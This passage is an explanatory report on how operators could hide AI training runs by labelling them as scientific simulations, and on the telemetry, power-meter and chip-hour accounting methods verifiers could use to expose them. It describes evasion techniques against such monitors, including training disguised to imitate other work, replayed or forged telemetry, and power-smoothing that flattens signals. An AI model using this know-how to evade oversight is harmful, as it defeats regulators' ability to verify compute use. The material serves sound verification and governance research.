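# Disguising undeclared AI training as scientific simulation, and how it could be exposed

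## What is undeclared AI training, and why might a scientific simulation hide it?

Undeclared AI training is training an AI model without reporting it when a rule or an agreement requires a report. The largest models need thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and governments have started to write rules based on how much computation goes into a model. A developer who dislikes such a rule has a reason to call the computation something else. Scientific simulation is a plausible label because climate models and protein simulations use the same chips and can run for as long, and scientists aren't expected to report them to an AI regulator.

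The verifier is the outside party that checks what the computers did, such as a regulator or the inspectors of a treaty. It starts from a declaration, a statement of what work ran, on which chips and for how long. The operator, who controls the computers, may have something to hide, and so may a user who only borrows them.

### Two loops on the same chips

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. The work goes in steps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break a training step into three functions that a checker could look for in the code. In the forward pass the model, with its current weights W_i, processes a batch of data X_i, and a loss function L turns the result into one number for how wrong it was. The backward pass computes the gradient g_i, which gives for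 every weight the direction in which the loss changes. The update rule u then shifts the weights, using this gradient and possibly earlier ones:

$$g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i)), \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

A simulation also advances in steps, but what changes is a description of a physical system. A climate model holds temperature, wind and humidity for every cell of a grid over the globe; a molecular simulation holds the position and velocity of every atom. At each time step the program computes rates of change F from the present state S (forces between atoms, flows between cells) and moves the state forward by a small interval Δt. In the simplest scheme:

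$$S_{t+\Delta t} = S_t + \Delta t \cdot F(S_t)$$

Real simulation codes use better schemes than this, but their loops have the same structure. The time interval has to be tiny. In molecular simulations it is typically about two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps.

In both loops, each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't run at the same time. To go faster, each step has to be spread over many chips, which then have to wait for one another. In training, each chip typically processes its own part of the batch, and then all the chips combine their gradients. In a simulation, each chip typically handles a region of space and exchanges border values with the chips handling adjacent regions. From outside, both look like a large block of chips alternating regularly between arithmetic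 and communication, with interruptions to save a checkpoint from which the job can resume if a machine fails.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) listed the features they expected of AI training at the largest scale. These were tens of thousands of accelerators (chips that do many arithmetic operations in parallel), fairly constant use of them, regular patterns of communication, and little traffic with outside networks. A very large climate simulation could have most of those features. They also point out that scientific computing sometimes uses AI accelerators, so the type of chip doesn't show whether a job is training or simulation.

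Training and simulation loops do differ internally. Training includes a backward pass, which ordinary simulation lacks, although weather centres run "adjoint" models that do something similar. Training also takes in fresh data at every step, whereas many simulations need little beyond their own previous state. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while training can use 16 bits or fewer. A monitor would have to detect such differences.

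### From FLOP to chip-hours

Rules measure training in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Data centres count and bill in chip-hours. To convert, one needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which the job really achieves. The H100, an Nvidia accelerator that serves as a common yardstick, peaks at about 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. At 40% utilisation:

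$$0.40 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.42 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per chip-hour}$$

$$10^{25} \div (1.42 \times 10^{18}) \approx 7 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

That is 10,000 H100s for 29 days, or 1,000 of them for nearly ten months.

The figure is accurate to within about a factor of two. Baker and colleagues describe utilisation of around 50% as common in training, which would lower the figure to 5.6 million chip-hours. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That is 13 million chip-hours for each 10^25 FLOP, and implies a peak nearer 630 teraFLOP per second than 989. The H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who can train that way needs fewer chip-hours.

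Chip-hours are a safer measure than FLOP for comparing simulation with training. An H100 peaks at about 67 teraFLOP per second in 64-bit arithmetic, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. A declaration that gives only the FLOP of a 64-bit simulation may therefore badly understate how much training the same chips could have done in the same time.

### Which runs someone has to report

As of late 2026, the European Union comes closest to requiring providers to report training runs. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to reach it, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, about 70,000 chip-hours, as part of its test for whether a model counts as general-purpose.

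Amendments that took effect in July 2026 gave companies more time on high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Steptoe says they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission can fine providers of such models from 2 August 2026. The regulatory threshold may still change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were about to pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

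The Act exempts scientific research, though the exemption is not specific to simulations. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as covering only models that a provider purposefully builds and deploys for science, not in-house use in general. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

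A simulation that trains no model needs neither exemption, because the Act does not cover it. But if a verifier catches an operator training a model, the operator can still invoke the exemptions by claiming that the model was for science or had not reached the market. If the model never leaves the laboratory, it is arguable whether EU law required the operator to report the run.

The United States had a more direct rule until January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. The 2023 order required reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or about 70 million chip-hours, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) notes. Heim and colleagues describe a companion measure under which cloud providers would have had to report foreign customers who trained at that scale. California's SB 53 of 2025 uses the same threshold to define a frontier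 model, but its main duties concern safety frameworks, transparency reports at release and serious incidents, so it would expose a hidden run only indirectly.

International limits on AI training exist only as proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China, for instance, could each confirm that the other's known data centres are not being used for training runs above an agreed size. Baker and colleagues consider rules on any use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Much of the technical work on verification is meant for agreements like these, and a rival state has the motive and the means to disguise a run well.

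### Why science makes good cover

Reuel and colleagues note that the owner of a large cluster may want to prove that it ran a big non-AI job, such as a climate simulation, because such a job falls outside AI regulation. They list this as an open problem, since no established method lets the owner do so. A dishonest owner therefore loses little by claiming to have run a simulation, because even an honest owner cannot prove it.

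Nobody can show directly that a data centre did no training, so Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for its chip-hours instead. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, and the two then check whether enough chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. If the verifier cannot confirm an entry, the hours it covers count as unexplained. A centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year to account for, and a run of 10^25 FLOP needs 8% of them. A science programme that uses a tenth of such a centre, and that the verifier accepts on trust, is therefore large enough to hide such a run.

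Declared training is in some ways easier to check than declared science, because the verifier knows what training code should contain. Baker and colleagues suggest testing it for the forward pass, backward pass and update described above. Scientific codes have no common template. A climate model and a molecular simulation have little in common beyond the time step, and much scientific computing has no time step.

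Scher and Thiergart favour capping the bandwidth between groups of chips, for instance groups of 128, so that the chips can still answer users' questions with a finished model but cannot efficiently join in a large training run. The cap would probably also cripple simulations spread over thousands of chips, because they have to exchange data at every time step. Science would therefore need an exemption, which a developer could exploit by disguising training as a simulation.

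What the literature offers instead is fairly thin. Baker and colleagues, who treat other parts of verification at length, give non-AI work in AI data centres a short list of options:

- The operator could move the job to chips not specialised for AI, or do the scientific task with neural networks, so that the verifier can check it as an AI job.
- The verifier could classify the job from its code, its data movement or the layout of the cluster.
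- The two could agree on a checking protocol built for that kind of simulation.
- Where the work is not sensitive, the operator could simply let the verifier look.

The first option would remove the cover entirely, but it would mean telling scientists which machines and methods to use. For the purpose-built protocol, Baker and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues point to proof-of-learning, in which a developer keeps evidence from a training run to show that the work took place. It is a shaky model, because Reuel and colleagues report that later researchers found ways to produce false proofs with little effort.

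The case for worrying about AI training disguised as scientific simulation does not depend on whether anyone has done it yet. Heim and colleagues write that disguise may become likely as the financial, criminal or political reward for avoiding oversight grows. They compare it to banking, where criminals split one large transfer into several small ones to stay under a reporting limit. Incentives alone don't show how often to expect such disguise, and cases of people misusing research computers for other ends, such as mining cryptocurrency, are at best weak evidence about it.

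### Who deceives whom, and about what

When a user rents chips or receives time on a research machine, the operator controls the hardware and holds records that the user cannot easily alter. An honest operator is therefore the verifier's best source of evidence against a dishonest user. Heim and colleagues judge billing data (which hardware, for how many hours) highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Power use and network traffic are a little easier to disguise, since a customer can change the job itself, though this would probably slow it down.

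A run is much harder to expose when the operator of the machine, rather than a user, wants to hide it, because the operator controls the logs, the billing records and the telemetry (readings that chips report about themselves). Scher and Thiergart assume such an operator, with a state's resources behind it. Because the operator controls these records, Baker and colleagues turn to sensors and network taps that both sides have inspected, and to the staff, some of whom might disclose the run. Heim and colleagues point out that some leading AI firms run their own data centres, so the user and the operator are the same company.

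What either of them might say falsely comes in three forms, and they call for different evidence.

The declared simulation may never run at all. For example, an operator could declare a climate model but use the chips to train an AI model the whole time. There would then be no simulation output, and a verifier might notice either that the chips did not behave as they would when running a climate model or that nobody can produce the results.

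An incomplete account is subtler, because every statement in it about the science may be true. The simulation ran, and its output would pass inspection. But training also ran, either on other chips in the same building or during hours that the declaration attributes to the simulation. Suppose a simulation needs 3 million H100-hours but is declared as using 10 million. The remaining 7 million hours are enough for 10^25 FLOP of training. Proof that the simulation ran would not expose this, so the verifier has to know how much computing the simulation should have needed.

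With a false purpose, the user misstates why they want the computing time. A scientific project applies for a research allocation, receives it, and spends some or all of it on training an AI model that the proposal never mentioned. The machine's records might be entirely accurate, and the training could still go unnoticed unless somebody compares them with the proposal. The user is usually deceiving the operator, which is often a public computing centre. How much computing time could be diverted depends first on the size of the grants, since a project would need about 7 million H100-hours, or the equivalent on other chips, to reach even the European threshold.

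## Can a monitor recognise training that is labelled as a simulation?

An operator can label an AI training job as a climate simulation, but the chips still draw power and move data in the pattern of training. In three studies from 2026, monitors using readings of this kind of activity recognised undisguised training in well over 90% of cases. The studies mostly compared training with inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. They included little scientific computing and no complete scientific program, so they are much weaker evidence on whether a monitor could tell training from a genuine simulation.

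### What a monitor can read

The easiest readings to collect come from the chips. Nvidia's accelerators report telemetry through a software library called NVML. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine NVML values once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory the job occupies, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the computer. Collecting these values doesn't noticeably slow the job or expose source code, data or model weights, which should make it easier for companies and scientists to accept. Profiling tools give more detail about each small program that a chip runs, but Rahman and Tajdari report that one monitoring method built on such tools adds 12 to 53 times the original running time.

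An outside sensor doesn't rely on the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single accelerator and sampled the current 10 million times a second. The verifier can own such a probe, but somebody has to install one on each chip it wants to monitor, and the regulator would probably need people on site.

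A meter can also measure the power of a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out that two readings a second from such a meter are enough, provided that each reading averages over no more than half a second. One meter covers thousands of chips, but it records only their total power.

### Which features give training away

The forward and backward passes of a training step consist mostly of arithmetic, but the optimiser update, which changes the weights, reads and rewrites a large number of them while doing little arithmetic on each. Memory speed therefore limits the update, and the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp found this dip to be the clearest mark of training. They did not need their very fast probe to detect it, because nearly all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second. When they kept only one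 sample in 256, accuracy fell by two percentage points, to about 95%.

Inference never updates the weights, so the dip separates it well from training. Simulations are harder to distinguish from training because they rewrite their own state at every time step, and memory speed limits much of that work too. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) measured 47 configurations of eleven scientific applications and benchmarks on an AMD accelerator and found that memory bandwidth limited most of them. A simulation that alternates heavy arithmetic with rewriting a large array could therefore also produce power dips. It is not yet known whether a classifier would confuse these dips with those caused by optimiser updates.

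On a large cluster, the most visible feature of training is that the whole building's power draw rises and falls with each training step, as the chips alternate between arithmetic and communication. Drawing on published measurements, Kimpson and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power high for 55–80% of the time and roughly 30% lower while the chips communicate. The swing comes from many chips acting together. When the team measured a single A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, its draw of about 370 watts changed by only a few watts.

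Simulations also have a rhythm, but often at a different speed. A molecular simulation that simulates one microsecond a day takes some 5,800 steps a second, far too many for a building meter to follow, so a strong power swing once a second would need some other explanation. Climate models can be much slower. Suppose a very detailed one has a time step of ten seconds and simulates a month for every day of running. It takes three steps a second, and if it recalculates radiation only every third or fourth step, its power may well rise and fall about once a second. These figures are invented, but they show why a monitor might do well with one science and badly with another.

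Rahman and Tajdari put more weight on energy. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as only processing it. An operator can change when it uses that energy but cannot avoid using it without giving up the training. This is a good argument when the declared work is inference, because the verifier can compare energy with the amount of text processed. A simulation processes no text, so the verifier would need to know how much energy the declared simulation should have used. That depends on what was declared, so a general classifier cannot determine it.

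Simple averages are not enough to distinguish training even from inference, which is running a neural network without training it. Rahman and Tajdari tested arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, and found that 101 of 286 inference setups fell within the range of training. Their classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time, such as how regularly the pattern of power use repeats and how memory use grows after the start.

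### Does numerical precision still separate the two?

Many simulations need 64-bit numbers and training does not, so a simulation might use a chip's 64-bit units while training uses its tensor cores, which multiply matrices of low-precision numbers very quickly. To check this, a monitor would need to see which circuits the chip was using, and none of the nine NVML values shows that. Rahman and Tajdari mention more detailed counters, including one for tensor-core activity, as a possible addition.

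The distinction is weakening because chip makers now give the space on their AI chips to low precision. Świrydowicz and colleagues list a 64-bit matrix speed of 40 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's B200 and only 1.3 trillion for the later B300. Researchers have responded by emulating 64-bit matrix multiplication on the low-precision units, usually with a method named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. The original version splits each matrix into slices:

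$$A = \sum_i A_i, \qquad B = \sum_j B_j, \qquad AB = \sum_i \sum_j A_i B_j$$

After scaling, the entries of each slice fit into 8 bits. The tensor cores multiply the slices, and the program adds the products at higher precision. Full 64-bit accuracy requires seven or eight slices of each matrix, and so up to 64 multiplications, but the program can skip some that would not affect the result.

A newer version, Ozaki scheme II, needs fewer low-precision multiplications. It scales the entries to whole numbers and picks 15 or 16 divisors, no two of which share a common factor. For each divisor, it multiplies the matrices while keeping only the remainders, which fit into 8 bits. The program then uses the Chinese remainder theorem to reconstruct the complete product from the remainders. This replaces one 64-bit matrix multiplication with about 16 low-precision ones, which saves time on a chip whose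 low-precision units are hundreds or thousands of times faster than its 64-bit units.

Mukunoki (2025) reports in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* that by 2025 emulation was already faster than 64-bit hardware on chips with fast 8-bit integer units. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured speedups of up to about fivefold on the B200 and, for the largest matrices, up to 80-fold on the GB300, which has very little 64-bit hardware. Small matrices ran more slowly under emulation on every chip they tried. Emulation is also moving to the number formats that AI developers prefer. Nvidia sharply cut the integer units on the B300, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) names 8-bit floating point, which developers can also use for training, as the likely basis for future emulation.

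Some scientific programs already do heavy matrix work in low precision. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration of Ab Initio Electronic Structure Calculations* (2026) used 8-bit tensor cores to calculate how electrons behave in matter. The scientific program did not need to be changed, because a tool intercepted its calls for matrix multiplication and redirected them. *GPU acceleration of the numerical-atomic-orbital DFT code OpenMX with GEMMul8* (2026) describes a similar adaptation of OpenMX, a program for studying molecules and solids. A monitor that treated heavy low-precision matrix work as a sign of AI would wrongly flag these jobs.

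Researchers disagree about how widely emulation will be used. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that it suits less than 10% of scientific computing, because it only helps programs that spend most of their time multiplying large, dense matrices. Ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks they examined do not, including codes for fluid flow, heat conduction and molecular dynamics. The eleventh appears to be Linpack, which tests computer speed and is not a scientific application. Eleven programs are a small basis for an estimate about a whole field. Świrydowicz and colleagues also work for AMD, which is preparing a chip with strong 64-bit hardware. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that 8-bit emulation can replace 64-bit hardware. However, his speed-ups are projections, and his table keeps some kinds of calculation on the 64-bit units because emulation would slow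 them down. For grid-based models and molecular dynamics, the measurements support Świrydowicz and colleagues.

Precision can still help a monitor recognise training, but only in combination with the name of the program. Intense low-precision matrix work is normal for an electronic-structure calculation but would be hard to explain for a conventional ocean model. Even for an ocean model, an innocent explanation is possible, because scientists have begun to replace computationally demanding parts of simulations with neural networks. Heavy use of the 64-bit units while the tensor cores are idle suggests that the job is not training.

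The choice of chip is also a clue. The H100 is about 50 times faster than the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic, so a verifier could reasonably ask why anybody would run an ordinary 64-bit simulation on B300s. Any signature check, which compares a job with recordings of the declared work, would need fresh recordings for each type of chip, because the same simulation behaves differently on different chips. Świrydowicz and colleagues project that about 50 of the 131 calculations they measured would go from being limited by memory to being limited by arithmetic on Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and about 100 would on AMD's MI455X.

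### How well classifiers have done on real chips

Computing centres wanted to recognise jobs from telemetry before anyone proposed doing so for AI rules, mainly to use their machines more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues released 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster and invited others to classify them. Their best method identified the right type of neural network 93% of the time, using about 60 seconds of readings from seven sensors.

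That result was impressive, but it doesn't show that a monitor can tell training from simulation. Every labelled job was a neural network, in one of 26 classes, and scientific applications were to be added later. Rahman and Tajdari cite the work as evidence that one can distinguish machine learning from other computing, but the labelled set included no other computing.

Rahman and Tajdari built a much broader collection. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200:

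| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| AI training, undisguised | 446 |
| AI training, disguised | 421 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle chips and miscellaneous | 48 |

They cut the telemetry into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. On runs not used to fit it, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It also worked on nine types of chip that were missing from the data used to fit it, with accuracy above 99% on each.

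The 3.06% false-alarm rate may not hold for scientific computing. Only 65 of the 537 runs without training were scientific, and these were basic calculations such as Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, and n-body simulations, which follow particles that attract one another. If each run contributed about the same number of windows, the false alarms were equivalent to about 16 runs. The rate for scientific runs could therefore be anywhere from zero, if none of the false alarms came from them, to about a quarter, if all of them did. The published results don't give a separate error rate for scientific computing.

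Gargiulo and Kulp used fewer kinds of hardware but a much more detailed signal. They made 930 five-second recordings on one Nvidia H200. 510 recordings captured training and 170 captured inference, using 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first separated AI from non-AI work and then training from inference. It classified 97% of recordings correctly, including for language models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

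The 25 non-AI workloads included Fourier transforms, sorting, copying memory, generating random numbers and multiplying sparse matrices, plus an idle chip. Simulations use several of these operations, but each recording contained only one operation running in a loop. A climate model runs dozens of different calculations, exchanges data with other chips and occasionally stops to write results to disk. A monitor that can recognise the individual operations may therefore not recognise a whole simulation.

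### A meter detects a schedule, not learning

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so they generated artificial power traces from a mathematical model of one. Their detector searches for the rhythm of the training steps. In real training this rhythm drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when a network link becomes congested. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

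The detector therefore follows the beat as it moves. It divides five minutes of power readings into N overlapping frames and calculates for each frame j how far every frequency k stands out from the others, a quantity L_j(k). It then searches for the path of frequencies k_1, ..., k_N with the highest score:

$$V = \frac{1}{N} \max_{k_1,\dots,k_N} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \lambda \sum_{j=2}^{N} |k_j - k_{j-1}| \right]$$

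The first sum rewards a path that stays on strong frequencies, and the second subtracts a penalty λ for each jump. A high V means something in the building has a steady or slowly drifting rhythm. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of inference traces, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs at every level of drift.

Nothing in this formula depends on what the chips are calculating. To see how much that matters, Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier more help: eight features of the power trace in place of one, and three different classifiers. Each classifier separated training from inference perfectly. They then tried five loads that train no model:

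- a complete training step whose result the program throws away
- a calculation of gradients with no update of the weights
- a non-AI calculation running in a loop with a training-like cycle
- a power controller that switches the load up and down
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

Every classifier scored all five as training, in at least 97% of traces.

This result does not give a false-alarm rate for science, because the trace for the non-AI loop was made by softening the edges of a training trace, so it resembled training by construction. How many real simulations have such a cycle is unknown. The test does show that if a real simulation has one, the classifiers have no protection against mistaking it for training. A classifier's answer depends only on the trace, so any classifier will flag two jobs equally often if they produce the same traces. A faster meter does not change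 this. The discarded training step, for example, is physically the same as real training until the program deletes the new weights.

For a verifier, the value of a flag depends on how often the declared simulation would set it off by itself. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{training} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{simulation} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{training})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{simulation})} \times \frac{P(\text{training})}{P(\text{simulation})}$$

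With Rahman and Tajdari's pooled rates, the first factor on the right is 98.9 divided by 3.06, or about 32. If one declared simulation in a thousand is really training, a single flag raises the probability that the job is training from 0.1% to about 3%. That justifies a closer look but not an accusation, and checking every flag burdens genuine scientists. If the declared simulation has a training-like cycle, the factor is about 1 and the flag provides almost no evidence either way.

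The absence of a flag is good evidence against ordinary, undisguised training, but it does not show that the declared climate model ran. The chips could have been mining cryptocurrency or answering chatbot requests. A power reading therefore cannot confirm the label "simulation", and it can refute the label only with separate knowledge of how that simulation behaves.

### What happens when the operator disguises the run

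All three studies also tested operators who try to hide their training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternated between inventing disguises and improving the classifier, ending with 20 families of disguise. These included changing how busy the chip appears, using less memory, imitating other work, passing training off as inference, and spreading training over several chips. In the most demanding test, they left one family at a time out of the data used to fit the classifier, then tested the classifier on that family. It recognised 92% of this unfamiliar training on average, and at least 99.6% when the training used several chips at once. The multi-chip result is encouraging for a verifier because large models always need many chips, although no test involved more than eight.

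One family of disguises, in which training imitates either a Fourier transform or cryptocurrency mining, bears directly on the false label. A classifier fitted only on honest work recognised 18–27% of this training. When it was also fitted on the other disguises, but still not on any examples of imitation, it recognised 99.1%. A monitor therefore needs to be fitted on examples of disguised training before anyone relies on it, and even examples of quite different disguises seem to help. However, the result combines the Fourier and mining imitations, and a Fourier transform is a single operation, far simpler to imitate or recognise than a working simulation.

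The hardest disguises reduced detection to about 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's study, and to 48–88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's before they added a further rule. Kimpson and colleagues detected training in 27% of five-minute windows under the hardest disguises, but caught 87% of these runs within a day.

Disguising training also made it slower or less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises on all 17 of their language models. For the four models whose speeds they report, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. At those rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP that takes about 7 million H100-hours undisguised would take between 10 and 23 million. The extra hours would have to appear in the operator's accounts, and a declared simulation would have to be large enough to cover them. Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguises that worked best against their detector needed 93–267% more computation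 to reach the same model quality. They measured this with a model of only 30 million parameters, so the penalty for a large model may be different.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such evasion does not make economic sense at the frontier of AI. That is plausible for a company competing on cost, but a government that wants one forbidden model badly enough might accept three times the cost, particularly if it already owns the chips.

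It is also unclear whether training disguised as a simulation would incur the same overhead. All four of Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises imitate inference. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold on inference, and their eight disguises were meant to avoid detection in a building that had declared inference. Only a few of Rahman and Tajdari's 20 families involve any non-AI work. Imitating a simulation could add more overhead, since the operator would have to reproduce a particular program's behaviour, or less, if that program's rhythm is already close to that of training.

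No study has compared disguised training with a full production science code, such as a climate model or a molecular dynamics package running on several connected machines. The experiment would need no new technology, because public computing centres run such codes every day. Researchers could record the telemetry and power use of a few dozen codes, report the false alarms for each, and test whether training can pass for any of them. Until then, the 97% and 98% figures are best read as results for distinguishing AI training from AI inference and simple calculations.

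### Why telemetry needs protection from forgery

All the telemetry results depend on the readings being genuine. That is a fair assumption when a customer rents chips from an honest cloud company, but not when the operator of the machines has something to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings, or record those of a permitted job and replay them while a hidden one runs. A better classifier would not help, because its input would not come from the hidden job.

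For this reason Rahman and Tajdari require three things of the hardware. First, the monitoring program must read its values through a path that the operator's software cannot alter. Second, the chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and each message must contain a fresh, unpredictable number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot pass off an old recording as new. Third, the hardware must confirm that the monitoring program is the approved version and not a copy that labels everything harmless. They built none of these protections, and they present their 98.2% result as conditional on all three. They also point to work by Monfared and colleagues on timing and memory signals that would stay useful even if the operator controls both the chip and its host computer.

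An independent power measurement offers a partial check in the meantime. On one desktop machine, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's own power readings with those of a household smart plug. For undisguised work, the plug showed a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the computer, plus 0.97 watts for each watt the chip reported. Several disguises loaded the computer's main processor heavily, which the plug recorded but the chip's readings missed. An operator who forged the chip's readings would have to make them agree with an outside meter second by second.

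The meter must be well placed as well as sealed. Data centres have good reasons to install equipment that smooths out the power swings of AI training, because these swings can disturb the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues note that such equipment could flatten the swings before they reach a meter at the edge of the site. The verifier would then have to place a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips, or on the equipment itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

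## What must be declared so that training run beside a real simulation shows up?

When training runs beside a real simulation, the simulation's output is real too, so checking it cannot expose the training. The verifier needs an account of everything the chips did, detailed enough to work out how much computing each declared job needed.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that a declaration is both correct, meaning everything in it is true, and complete, meaning it leaves nothing out.

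Counting chip-hours can expose training on other chips or at other times, but not training that shares a chip with the simulation at the same time, because the simulation already accounts for those hours. The chip may well have spare capacity for training, since many scientific codes spend much of their time waiting for memory.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Chip-hour accounting needs both the number of hours in use and the number that the declared work explains. The hours in use are fairly easy to count. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that power each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident seals. Working out how many hours a declared job explains is harder. They describe three methods for doing this, designed mainly for AI jobs.

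The simplest assumes that the job ran efficiently:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{operations the declared work needed}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

The verifier assumes a high utilisation so that the operator cannot use a small job to account for many chip-hours by claiming that it ran slowly. With scientific codes, this assumption could cast suspicion on an honest laboratory. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. If an honest simulation reaches 4% of peak and the verifier assumes 40%, the formula accounts for only a tenth of the hours, and the laboratory appears to be hiding the rest. The verifier therefore needs a utilisation figure for the particular code rather than for the chip.

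Another method uses power readings to estimate how many operations the chips executed, and compares that with the number the declared work needed. Honest jobs often execute more than the minimum. For example, AI developers repeat some calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. If the verifier accepts that much repetition without checking it, an operator who repeated nothing could use the difference for hidden work.

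Under the remaining method, the signature check, a chip-hour counts as explained only if the chip's physical behaviour during that hour matched the declared job. This could also expose two jobs sharing a chip, if the two together behave differently from the declared job alone.

### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed that an inspector should get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips are running approved work, and record their power draw and other outward signs of activity. The inspector would then monitor only those signs, and look at the code again if they changed. This has an advantage over a general classifier of training because the disguised work would have to look like the particular job the operator declared, rather than just unlike training.

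Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea on one Nvidia H200 running a small language model of 168 million parameters. A Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in the current through a cable, took about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The check works as follows:

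1. The verifier cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each. These describe the pattern of the current, not its strength.
2. A program fits a model to windows of declared work only. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which splits the data at random again and again. A window that only a few splits separate from the others gets a high score, meaning that it is unusual.
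3. The verifier sets a threshold, using separate recordings of declared work.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second. An alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold, and ends after five in a row score below it.

If s(x) is the score of window x, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\{\, s(x) : x \text{ in the threshold recordings} \,\}$$

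where Q is a quantile. With α at 5%, as in the main test, 5% of the windows in the threshold recordings score above τ. No example of training enters any of these steps.

Kimpson then hid training in several ways, including running it alongside the declared inference. The check flagged every window of side-by-side training and at least 99.9% of the windows under each of the other disguises. On a separate day of recordings, training alternated with declared inference in 188 complete episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. About a quarter of the episodes began while an alarm was already on, and Kimpson counted these as detected.

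These detection rates are excellent, but there is much less evidence on false alarms. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during which the chip was idle for 8.35 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. It raised none during text generation, but that period was too short to rule out a rate of up to 6.3 an hour. Even at one alarm every eight hours or so, a centre with a probe on each of 1,000 chips would get about 120 alarms an hour.

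The operator in this test was also fairly unsophisticated. Kimpson did not adjust the disguises to defeat this check, and left out the one that had reduced detection most in earlier studies. Scher and Thiergart assume a state-backed operator that could run any code it liked to imitate approved work.

### When the recordings are wrong

The recordings of declared work come from the operator's own chips, so they may be incomplete or the operator may have corrupted them. Kimpson distinguishes two kinds of failure by what the verifier would notice.

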